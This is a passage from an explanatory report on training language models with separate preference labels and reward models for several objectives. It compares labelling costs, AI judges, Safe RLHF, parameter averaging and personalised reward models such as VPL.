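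Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when the two were merged into one question. Random choices between two options would match half the time, so separating the questions raised agreement from about 12 points above chance to about 19 for helpfulness and 17 for safety.

The difference is larger than it looks. If every pair is equally hard and every annotator is equally likely to pick the response most people would pick, 69.0% agreement on helpfulness implies that each annotator picks it 81% of the time, and 61.7% agreement on the merged question implies 74%. A majority vote among three people on the merged question would pick it 83% of the time, so one label on helpfulness is nearly as reliable as three merged labels. This is only a rough guide, because real pairs vary in difficulty and some of the disagreement may be persistent.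 But it does mean that a builder can recover part of the cost of separate questions by asking fewer people.

The researchers also checked at least 10% of the labels in each batch against their own judgements, and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of those they checked. On the merged question, average agreement fell below 80%, so a typical batch would have failed. Such disagreement would be expected if the researchers and the annotators weighed safety against helpfulness differently.

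Many of the prompts in this project concerned harmful requests, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so separate questions would probably help less on everyday prompts. The annotators' guides also explained at length how to tell the two criteria apart, which may have given the separate questions an advantage over the merged one. Even on the narrower question of helpfulness, annotators disagreed on 31% of comparisons. The study can't show how much of that was noise and how much was persistent disagreement.

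Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that crowdworkers could struggle to judge each criterion separately, so they wrote two guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. A developer has to pay for this preparation before collecting any usable labels, and every new objective needs its own definition, examples and test questions.

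### Prices and a worked budget

Lambert's 2026 textbook puts the price of a human preference label at about $1 to more than $10, and the price of an AI label at less than $0.01. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave a lower range in 2025, $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. A 2023 estimate was $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one. Human labels cost about 11 times as much as AI labels in the 2023 estimate and at least 100 times as much in Lambert's.

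The price of a human label depends largely on who does the work and how long it takes. Dai and colleagues' contract worked out to average wages of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least about twice the local average. At $8 an hour, a dollar pays for seven and a half minutes of an annotator's time, before the vendor's own costs. Doctors and experienced programmers cost far more, and a long technical answer can take much longer to check.

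Suppose a builder wants labels from three annotators on each of 10,000 pairs, at $1 a judgement:

| Design | Every label usable | Half the labels discarded |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Five objectives, each asked separately | $150,000 | $300,000 |

The second column assumes that the builder buys twice as many labels as it will keep, which is roughly what the exclusions in HelpSteer2 would require. At $10 a judgement, the most expensive design costs $3 million. On these figures, going from one question to five raises the cost as much as going from three annotators to fifteen.

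### Does the cost grow in proportion to the number of objectives?

Researchers often treat the cost of labels as proportional to the number of objectives. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assigns a cost of one unit to each objective label, even when several labels concern the same pair of responses.

This is accurate if a different person answers each question, because everyone has to read the prompt and both responses from scratch. But HelpSteer2's annotators rated all five attributes in one sitting, and Dai and colleagues' annotators also judged both criteria. Once someone has spent several minutes on two long answers, saying which is wordier takes seconds. A better formula is

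cost = pairs × annotators × (reading cost + objectives × cost of each answer)

The total still rises in a straight line as the builder adds objectives, but it doesn't start from zero. If reading accounts for most of the work, five questions cost much less than five times as much as one. The table keeps the price of a single-question judgement at $1 and varies the share of that dollar that pays for reading:

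| Share of the $1 that pays for reading | Cost of five answers from one annotator | Total for 10,000 pairs and three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $150,000 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $90,000 |
| 80% | $1.80 | $54,000 |
| 90% | $1.40 | $42,000 |

These shares are illustrative, and a builder should time a pilot before relying on them. If 80% is about right, labelling five objectives costs 1.8 times as much as labelling one, and the objection that separate labels are too expensive is much weaker.

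Some objectives, however, require work beyond reading the response. Verbosity is obvious from reading it, but checking correctness may mean looking up every factual claim. HelpSteer2's guidelines included an "unsure" option for annotators who couldn't verify key information, and HelpSteer3's encouraged annotators to search the internet. Marking a response against 14 categories of harm is also slower than picking a favourite. The builder should therefore estimate a separate answering cost for each objective.

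Different objectives may also need different labellers. If doctors judge medical accuracy and patients judge whether an explanation is clear, both groups have to read the responses, so the costs add up almost as Vu and colleagues assume.

Having one person rate every attribute can also make the labels less independent. The 0.943 correlation in HelpSteer2 may partly reflect annotators who formed one overall impression and repeated it. To check, the builder could send a few hundred responses to separate groups, with each group rating a single attribute. If the correlation falls by more than the random errors of two separate groups would explain, then using one annotator for every attribute saved money partly because annotators weren't judging each attribute separately.

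The amount of labelling also depends on whether annotators rate responses or compare them. Wang and colleagues chose ratings for the original HelpSteer because the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of that number. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons per objective. With only two responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, ratings lose this advantage because one comparison replaces two ratings.

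Ratings also produce ties. HelpSteer2 turned its helpfulness ratings into winners and losers by dropping every pair with equal scores, which left 7,221 of about 10,150 training pairs. A builder who needs a winner on each objective should expect to lose a similar share of pairs, or should also ask annotators to compare the responses directly.

### Letting AI judges label each objective

An AI judge is an obvious choice for labelling many objectives because fatigue doesn't limit how many questions it can answer. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Labelling 10,000 pairs once on each of five objectives takes 50,000 labels, which cost $500 from an AI judge at $0.01 each, or $50,000 from people at $1 each.

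According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The studies mostly measure benchmark performance, which is a weak test of whether the labels represent what different people want.

Wang and colleagues object in the HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, so its errors carry over into any dataset it labels. That score is now well out of date, because judges have improved greatly since GPT-4. They also object that OpenAI's terms of use restrict what developers can do with its models' output. Developers still need to check the terms for whichever judge they choose.

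A judge will usually pick a winner even where people are split, as the WildBench judge did when some models complied and others refused, so better judges don't solve the problem of disagreement. Asking a separate question for each objective helps up to a point, because the judge can rate one response as more compliant and the other as more cautious without deciding which matters more. But if people disagree about what counts as harmful, the harmlessness label still reflects one opinion, and running the same judge five times doesn't add other people's opinions.

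AI labels are therefore safest for objectives on which people mostly agree, given a clear definition. A simple formula may even be enough for some. To evaluate its trained models, the original HelpSteer paper measured verbosity by character count and complexity by Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text. These measures cost nothing, but they miss distinctions that the annotators' guidelines capture. For example, a character count doesn't show that a 200-word answer is long for a yes-or-no question but short for an essay.

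### Sending only the hard items to people

A builder can also have an AI judge label everything and pay people to label only the items that are difficult for the judge. If people label 20% of the 10,000 pairs, with three annotators answering five separate questions at $1 each, the human labels cost $30,000 and the AI labels $500. HelpSteer2 applied a similar policy to human annotators, adding more only when the first three disagreed strongly. It used an average of 3.41 annotators per sample instead of five, a saving of 32%.

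The saving depends on identifying which pairs need human labels. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model was about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and the same may be true of an AI judge. If so, a system that sends people only the low-confidence pairs will leave the AI to label many of the pairs people disagree on. Asking several AI models and forwarding the pairs on which they disagree might work better, but models trained on similar data can have the same preferences.

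HelpSteer2's rule also has a gap, because it measured disagreement only on helpfulness. If three annotators had agreed that a response was helpful but rated its verbosity 0, 2 and 4, HelpSteer2 would not have sought a fourth rating.

The best protection is to also send people a random sample of all pairs, say 5%, whatever the judge's confidence. At the same prices, this adds at most $7,500, and it lets the builder measure the judge's error rate for each objective on the pairs it would have labelled itself. With 500 pairs, an estimated error rate of 10% would have a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way. If the judge does well on verbosity and badly on harmlessness, the builder can move human labellers from verbosity to harmlessness.

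### Choosing which objective to ask about

A builder can buy only the labels that seem likely to change the policy, instead of labelling every pair on every objective. Active learning methods usually choose which pairs to label. In November 2026, Vu and colleagues described a method that chooses a pair and an objective together, so an annotator might judge which of two responses is more harmless without judging which is more helpful.

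The method works in rounds. The policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. For each objective, a small model predicts which response the label would favour. The system then scores every possible question by multiplying two quantities:

- the gap between the policy's current preference for the first response and the predicted preference under that objective
- how different the question is from those already answered for the same objective

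Suppose the policy favours response A with 50% probability. The predicted chance that A wins is 90% on harmlessness and 55% on helpfulness. These differ from the policy's 50% by 40 and 5 percentage points, so the system is much more likely to request a harmlessness label. The helpfulness label would probably change the policy little, even though its outcome is uncertain.

This rule tends to select pairs on which the objectives conflict. If the predictions for two objectives are 90% and 10%, the policy must differ from at least one of them by 40 percentage points or more. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of those selected from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 58–80% of those selected from HelpSteer. When Vu and colleagues excluded these pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Developers who delete conflicting examples to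 clean up their data may therefore be discarding useful ones.

Each method in the main comparison received 1,800 labels over six rounds. The table gives the average reward for Vu and colleagues' method, followed by the best result among random selection and two earlier active learning methods:

| Dataset | Objectives | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 10.72 vs 9.37 | 8.71 vs 8.27 | 9.66 vs 9.42 |
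| UltraFeedback | 4 | 80.01 vs 79.80 | 78.70 vs 78.60 | 75.46 vs 75.22 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 69.55 vs 69.46 | 69.67 vs 69.44 | 67.97 vs 67.92 |

The new method won every comparison, but with four or five objectives its margins were only 0.05 to 0.24 points. The standard deviations over three evaluation runs were 0.05 to 0.33 on the same datasets, so several of these wins could easily be due to chance. The gains were clearest with two objectives, where labelling everything costs the least anyway. On PKU-SafeRLHF, random selection also did better than both earlier methods with all three models.

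Reward models, rather than people, supplied the labels in these experiments, and the same reward models scored the trained policies. The results show that the method can learn efficiently from consistent automatic labels, which is much easier than learning from annotators who contradict themselves and one another. For HelpSteer, the average reward also includes complexity and verbosity, so a policy can score higher by writing longer and more difficult answers that users may not want.

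The assumption about cost matters even more. If reading a pair is 80% of the work of answering one question about it, $1,800 pays for either 1,800 single questions about different pairs or all five questions about 1,000 pairs, which is 5,000 labels. The system sometimes asks about the same pair under several objectives, which would narrow the difference, but carefully chosen single questions would still have to be worth far more than ordinary ones to make up for the repeated reading.

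With human annotators, it may be better to add up each pair's scores across the objectives, pick the pairs with the highest totals, and ask every quick question about those pairs. Choosing questions individually makes more sense when each objective needs a different specialist, or when one question, such as a medical fact check, costs much more to answer than the others.

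## Training and combining one reward model per objective

Once a builder has separate labels for each objective, training a reward model on each set requires only the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It is harder to decide how several scores for the same response should affect the policy's outputs.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y)

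Here r₁ to r_N are the scores on N objectives, and the weights w₁ to w_N add up to 1. The builder trains the policy on R as if it came from a single reward model.

Suppose a user asks how to fast for five days. Response A gives a full plan, while response B gives brief advice and tells the user to see a doctor first.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
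|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A ranks above B only when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6. Changing the weights can change the policy abruptly. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the ideal policy writes A 99.3% of the time under the first weights and 0.7% of the time under the second.

Weights are hard to interpret because separately trained reward models don't share a scale. The gap between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores depends on how consistently annotators prefer one to the other. If they pick the better response 90% of the time on helpfulness and 70% of the time on harmlessness, the gaps are 2.2 and 0.85, so equal weights give helpfulness about 2.6 times as much influence. In the fasting example, doubling every harmlessness score would move the tipping point from 0.6 to 0.75.

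*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. This is a sensible default, but it magnifies tiny differences on any objective where nearly all responses are equally good, such as coherence in HelpSteer2.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a reasonable compromise. For example, a response C that scores 1.8 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness is more helpful than B and safer than A, but no weights rank it first because A or B always has a higher total.

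### Maximising one score under a limit on another

Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model assigns higher costs to more harmful responses. Training aims to maximize the policy's reward while keeping its average cost within the limit.

An ordinary reward model can't support a limit like this, because its scores have no fixed zero point. Dai and colleagues set one with the safe or unsafe label that annotators gave each response. If H is the more harmful response in a pair and L the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

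loss = −log σ(C(H) − C(L)) − log σ(s_H × C(H)) − log σ(s_L × C(L))

where C is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two grow when an unsafe response has a negative cost or a safe response has a positive one. They work like extra comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is exactly 0. In the first round of the project, the cost model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly and put 96% of responses on the right side of zero. The second figure was about 85% in the next two rounds.

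A multiplier, λ, then sets the penalty for harm and changes during training:

maximise: average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

new λ = λ × e^(αλ(average cost + d))

The limit on average cost is −d, and α controls how fast λ moves. In the second round, d was 3, α was 0.04 and λ started at 0.5. An average cost of −1 exceeds the limit of −3, so one update would raise λ to 0.52. An average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.48. The combined objective is still a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost, but the builder doesn't have to guess the weights in advance.

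The main benefit of Safe RLHF is probably that it avoids having to guess a fixed weight, since in theory some fixed weight leads to the same ideal policy. Dai and colleagues trained a policy with each of seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, the extreme weights sacrificed one objective for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. A finer search might have come closer, but each extra weight would have required training another policy.

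After three rounds of Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the policy's responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model. The multiplier can't explain all of this improvement, because each round also included fresh labels and newly fitted reward and cost models. From the second round, the researchers also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

The limit also applies to the average cost, so it doesn't guarantee that each response is safe. In the fasting example, a rule that every response must score at least 0 on harmlessness would exclude A and select C. But a policy that wrote A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise would average exactly 0 on harmlessness and 2.33 on helpfulness, compared with 1.8 on helpfulness for always writing C. It would meet the limit while usually giving the harmful answer. Dai and colleagues chose an average because reinforcement learning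 can't easily guarantee the safety of every response. A stricter limit reduces the problem, and they tightened theirs from 0 to −3 after the first round.

A model can have an acceptable average harmlessness score and still give many harmful responses. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to Mistral-7B, using the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Average helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but average harmlessness barely changed, from 1.78 to 1.83, and the share of harmless responses fell from 69% to 68%. If the limit on average harm was near zero, the starting model already met it, so the limit would have done little to make training reduce harm further.

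At each training step, Li and colleagues' own method calculates how the policy's parameters should change to improve each objective. It rescales these changes to comparable sizes and combines them, without a limit or fixed weights, into an update that improves every objective at once, if such an update exists. The resulting policy scored 7.48 on helpfulness and 7.92 on harmlessness, and 84% of its responses were harmless. Separate gradients for each objective would take a lot of memory for a whole language model, so Li and colleagues use only the gradients of its last layer.

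### One network with several outputs

A builder doesn't need a whole network for each objective. A reward model's last layer only computes a weighted sum of the list of numbers that the other layers produce, so a shared network can compute several such sums:

r_k(x, y) = v_k · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the list and v_k contains the weights for objective k. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a list of 4,096 numbers, each new objective adds 4,096 parameters, or about 0.00006% of the total. One pass through the network produces every score. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward model used this design, with one output for each of its five attributes.

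The builder trains the network on the sum of the losses for all the objectives, skipping any objective that lacks a label for a given pair, so annotators don't have to judge every pair on every objective. The main drawback is that the scores can share errors. If the shared layers encode confident writing as accuracy, several scores may rise together, and a policy can exploit them all at once. Separate networks more often make different errors, though those that start from the same language model probably share many flaws.

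Another option is to state the objective in the reward model's input and run the same network once per objective. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that this worked better than separate reward models when training one policy on several preferences at once. They suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale.

### A policy for every set of weights

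If everyone will use the same policy, the builder needs only one set of weights and one training run. Costs multiply when different users should get different weights. Suppose the builder wants a policy for every possible combination of weights in steps of 10%:

| Objectives | Combinations of weights | Policies needed with parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 3 |
| 4 | 286 | 4 |
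| 5 | 1,001 | 5 |

The last column comes from Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method. The builder trains one policy per objective, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_N θ_N

Here θ₁ is the full set of parameters of the policy trained on the first objective, and the other θs are defined the same way. Changing the weights takes seconds because it needs no further training, and the result is a single policy that takes no more compute to run than any other policy of its size.

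Averaging two policies' parameters is different from averaging their behaviour, so it isn't obvious that it should work. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.52 on helpfulness and −11.77 on harmlessness, and one trained only for safety scored −7.21 and 13.05. If the scores changed linearly between the two policies, the averaged policy would score about 1.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, worse than the starting model on both. Averaging parameters is useful only if the policies remain similar enough for the averaged policy to do better than that.

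The results of averaging vary between models. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's scores from 0.25 to 0.46 on helpfulness and from −2.27 to 4.76 on harmlessness. With Mistral-7B, the averaged policy scored −1.81 on helpfulness, while two policies trained by direct preference optimization scored about 0.4.

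Jang and colleagues used parameter averaging to match users' stated preferences. Users could ask for language suited to a schoolchild or a PhD student, a concise or a thorough answer, and a friendly or an unfriendly tone. The researchers trained one policy for each of these six options and averaged three at a time to cover all eight combinations. Adding sassy and sarcastic tones doubled the number of combinations to 16 but required only two more policies.

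They compared the averaged policies with a single policy trained on all eight combinations, which received the user's preferences in its prompt. Excluding ties, the averaged policies won 53% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 but only 44% of those judged by humans. After the expansion to 16 combinations, the averaged policies won 59% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, but no human judges checked that result. GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so the human judgments deserve more weight. Averaging made it easier to add new preferences, but the evidence doesn't show that it produced better answers.

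*Rewards-in-Context* also requires only one policy. Yang and colleagues score existing responses with every reward model and write the scores into the prompts. The policy learns by imitation what kind of response goes with each set of scores. It then generates new responses for high target scores, and the researchers fine-tune it again on the better ones. When the policy is used, the system converts the user's weights into target scores. With two objectives weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the targets are the maximum score on the first and a score 60% of the way up the range on the second. Yang and colleagues report that the method took about 10% of the GPU time of training policies on weighted sums.

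Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, merge the policies repeatedly during training, so that they can't drift too far apart. Merging after every step is equivalent to training on a weighted sum, and merging only once at the end is Rewarded Soups. Ghari and colleagues tested an intermediate schedule on summaries of Reddit posts, merging every 40 steps out of 160:

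| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scores written into the prompt | 0.452 |
| Weighted sum | 0.453 |
| Policies merged once | 0.473 |
| Policies merged every 40 steps | 0.485 |

The researchers tried seven sets of merging weights for both merging methods and kept the best, which may account for some of the methods' lead over the weighted sum. Repeated merging also loses much of the convenience of Rewarded Soups because the weights influence training, so a user who wants very different weights may need a new training run.

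### What the builder has to train and store

PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, needs more than a policy and a reward model. It also uses a frozen copy of the starting model to measure drift, and a critic, which is a network that predicts the reward a response will receive. The table counts networks for N objectives and M sets of weights:

| Method | Reward networks to fit | Policies to train | Networks in memory during policy training |
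|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, separate reward models | N | M | N + 3 |
| Weighted sum, shared reward network | 1 | M | 4 |
| Safe RLHF, two objectives | 2 | One per limit | 6 |
| Rewarded Soups | N | N | 4 |
| Scores written into the prompt | N | 1 | 1 |

Safe RLHF needs six models because it estimates reward and cost separately, with a critic for each. In the last row, the reward models score before each round of fine-tuning, so they don't have to share memory with the policy while it is being trained.

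A frozen model needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, while a model in training needs about 16 with a common optimiser. For a 7-billion-parameter network, that is 14 GB or 112 GB. With networks of this size, ordinary RLHF takes about 252 GB before temporary storage. Adding a second frozen reward model brings this to 266 GB. Safe RLHF also trains a second critic, which brings the total to 378 GB.

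### Are several reward models expensive?

Fitting a reward model costs very little compared with paying people to label the data. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. The paper gives the cost as $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175. Even the corrected figure is thousands of times lower than the $0.50 to $1.00 the paper cites for one human annotation.

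That run trained a language model to write answers to maths problems by updating only a small set of added parameters. Training a reward model involves processing two responses per pair, and updating the whole network costs more. If it costs ten times as much per example, training five reward models on 10,000 pairs each would cost about $88, while human labels for the same pairs would cost $50,000 at $1 each.

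Reinforcement learning is the expensive part of the computation. Liang and colleagues timed several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using eight H100 GPUs, and had GPT-4o rate the results out of 10:

| Method | Policies trained | Hours | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal rate on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 31 | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1 | 19 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
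| Direct preference optimization, safety first | 1 | 1 | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | 4 | 4 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

The direct method in the third row uses the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise. Liang and colleagues call their own method preference vectors. They train one policy to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, using the same data with the labels reversed for the second, and subtract the second policy's parameters from the first's. They do the same for harmlessness, then add both differences to the starting model.

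The hours appear to be elapsed time on all eight GPUs, which would make the preference-vector run 32 GPU-hours, but the paper's appendix lists about 4 GPU-hours. Liang and colleagues also don't say whether the times include fitting the reward models. The methods differ in the quality of their results as well. The one-hour run produced a policy that was much less safe than the others, though it also refused far fewer harmless questions.

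Training two policies with Rewarded Soups took 31 hours, or about 15.5 hours each. Training one policy on two scores with Safe RLHF took 19 hours. This suggests that a second score and its critic add a few hours, while a second policy adds more than 15.

Training one policy for 15.5 hours on eight GPUs costs $372 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Training five policies to average would cost about $1,900, and training one for each of the 1,001 combinations in the earlier table would cost about $372,000. The previous section gave one estimate of $54,000 for labelling 10,000 pairs on five objectives. For a small model with human labels, the usual complaint about cost therefore applies to the labels but not to the reward models.

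If an AI judge supplies all 50,000 labels for $500, training even five small policies costs more than the data. Training also costs more than the data for very large models, because its cost grows with model size and the price of a label doesn't.

### Problems that a bigger budget doesn't solve

No set of weights can represent a preference that the objectives leave out. Suppose two explanations get the same scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, but one uses an analogy and the other uses formal notation. Every weighted sum gives them the same total, even for a user who always prefers the analogy. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that people's tastes change over time and may not fit a list drawn up in advance.

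Adding objectives can improve a policy on those objectives but make it worse on the earlier ones. Liang and colleagues began with preference vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness, then added one for psychological support and one for honesty. The new policy improved on both added objectives, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. All four scores were still better than the starting model's.

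Even when an objective has its own reward model, a single weight on its score cannot express a preference for a middle value. If verbosity is scored from 0 to 4 and a user likes answers around 2, a positive weight favours the longest answers and a negative weight favours the shortest. The builder could instead penalise distance from 2, but this requires ratings on a fixed scale. A model trained only on comparisons has no fixed score that means "medium".

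Someone also has to choose the weights, and the 2025 methods offer little help. Ghari and colleagues assume the weights are known. Liang and colleagues tried several strengths for their vectors, settled on 1 for each, and describe the best way to choose as an open problem. Users could set their own weights with sliders, but few people would know whether they want 0.5 or 0.7 on harmlessness, especially when the effect depends on how each reward model is scaled. A limit on harm, as in Safe RLHF, is easier to explain, though someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

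The reward model for a single objective can have the same problem as one trained on pooled labels, because annotators often disagree even about helpfulness alone. Suppose the 60/40 split from the earlier example is about which answer is more helpful. The helpfulness model then slightly favours the detailed answer, although the smaller group usually finds the short one more helpful. If someone from that group doubles the weight on helpfulness, the detailed answer's advantage doubles, and the policy becomes more likely to write the answer they don't want.

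## Learning each person's reward from ordinary comparisons

Someone who likes short answers may not know what weight to put on helpfulness, but their past choices show what they prefer. A personalised reward model can learn from those choices without a list of objectives or a separate label for each one. It needs either several labels known to come from the same person or some context about the person, such as a sentence describing what they want.

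### What two choices reveal

In the 60/40 example, 60% of people choose the detailed answer nine times in ten, and 40% choose it one time in ten. If a reward model knows nothing about a new user, its best prediction is a 58% chance that they prefer the detailed answer. Suppose the user has already chosen the short answer on two similar prompts. Someone in the concise group would do that with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and someone in the detailed group with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Bayes' rule then gives

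P(concise group) = (0.4 × 0.81) / (0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.982

and the predicted chance that this user prefers the detailed answer is

0.982 × 0.1 + 0.018 × 0.9 = 0.11

| Earlier choices | Chance the user is in the concise group | Predicted chance of preferring detail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 58% |
| One short | 86% | 21% |
| Two short | 98% | 11% |
| One short, one detailed | 40% | 58% |
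| Two detailed | 1% | 89% |

Averaged over all users, one earlier choice raises the accuracy of the best prediction from 58% to 82%. Three choices raise it to 88%, close to the 90% that a model would reach if it were given each user's group.

Real people are less consistent. If they choose against their usual preference 20% of the time, they contradict themselves on 32% of repeated questions, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. At this level of inconsistency, a user who picks the short response twice has a 91% probability of being in the concise group and a predicted 25% chance of preferring detail.

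The calculation also starts from facts a builder doesn't have: that there are two groups, how large they are and how each one chooses. And it assumes that a choice on one prompt is informative about the next, although someone who wants short recipes may want a long explanation of a medical result. A personalised reward model has to learn all of this from data. The main approaches differ in the data they need and in what they ask of a new user:

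| Approach | Training data | What a new user supplies | What the system works out for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable | Several labels per annotator, linked by an ID | A few choices | A vector, from one pass through an encoder |
| Mixture with a router | Pooled labels, plus a few hundred examples with context | A description of what they want | Weights on a handful of reward models |
| Shared features | Several labels per annotator, linked by an ID | About 10 to 50 choices | A vector of weights, fitted to the choices |
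| In-context adaptation | Several labels per annotator or group | A few choices, perhaps with response times | Nothing in advance, since the choices are part of the input |

### Encoding a user's choices as a vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced a method usually called VPL. An encoder network takes a handful of one user's labelled comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over a vector z. The system draws a z from this distribution, and the reward model computes r(x, y, z) from the prompt, the response and z. Nobody decides in advance what the entries of z mean. Training adjusts both networks together:

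maximise: average log P(user's choice given z) − β × KL(encoder's distribution of z ‖ standard normal)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, with rewards that now depend on z. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises the encoder for moving z away from a standard normal. The penalty is zero for an entry of z with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and 2.3 for an entry with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. This discourages the encoder from giving every annotator an arbitrary code, which would leave the reward model with no sensible way to score responses for anyone new.

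To adapt VPL to language models, Poddar and colleagues used a pretrained model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The encoder combines the lists from a user's comparisons into z, and a small network computes the reward from z and the list for the response being scored. Each training label appears several times, alongside different samples of the same user's other choices, so that the encoder learns to handle whichever questions a user has answered. A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and the encoder produces their z without further training.

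Training a policy on these rewards raises the same problem of scale as adding up objectives. A user who always picks the short answer might get a gap of 10, while a less consistent user with the same taste gets a gap of 1. A policy trained on both sets of rewards would mostly learn to please the first user. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward with a probability:

scaled reward of A = average, over other responses B, of P(A preferred to B given z)

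The rescaled reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is a Borda count for one person's predicted choices, so it doesn't mix different people's preferences as pooled training does. It still limits how much a very strong preference can count. The rescaling improved policies for simulated robots. In a maze task, dividing each reward by the user's average instead failed badly. The language experiments tested only the reward models' predictions.

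For those experiments, Poddar and colleagues built artificial users from UltraFeedback, the dataset with GPT-4's ratings on four objectives. In one version, half the users always prefer the more helpful response and half the more honest one. Another version adds users who care only about instruction following or truthfulness. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted choices:

| Reward model | Two types of user, GPT-2 | Four types, GPT-2 | Two types, Llama-2-7B |
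|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pooled | 49.8% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Mean and spread | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

Poddar and colleagues put their improvement over earlier methods at 10–25%. In this table, VPL beats the pooled model by 8 to 29 percentage points.

The pooled model is near chance because the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed. When two types of user always disagree, no single score can be more than 50% accurate. The filter makes sense for testing whether VPL can tell users apart, but it makes the benefit look larger than it would be on ordinary data. If annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs, the share Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref, a 25-point gain on those pairs would raise overall accuracy by about 10 points.

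VPL was fairly robust to mistakes in users' survey answers. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of a user's answers, VPL still did better than the pooled model. When they flipped half, it did no better, as expected, since the answers then contained no information.

### When the reward model ignores the user

VPL's most serious weakness is that the reward model can learn to do without z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the UltraFeedback experiments with newer Llama models:

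| Reward model | Two types, 3B | Four types, 3B | Two types, 8B | Four types, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pooled | 62.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 57.0% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Kim and Kim's version | 63.3% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

VPL scored within 0.3 points of the pooled model in every column. With four types of user, the encoder gave everyone practically the same z, a failure known as posterior collapse. As a result, VPL behaved like an ordinary pooled reward model even though it still had a user input.

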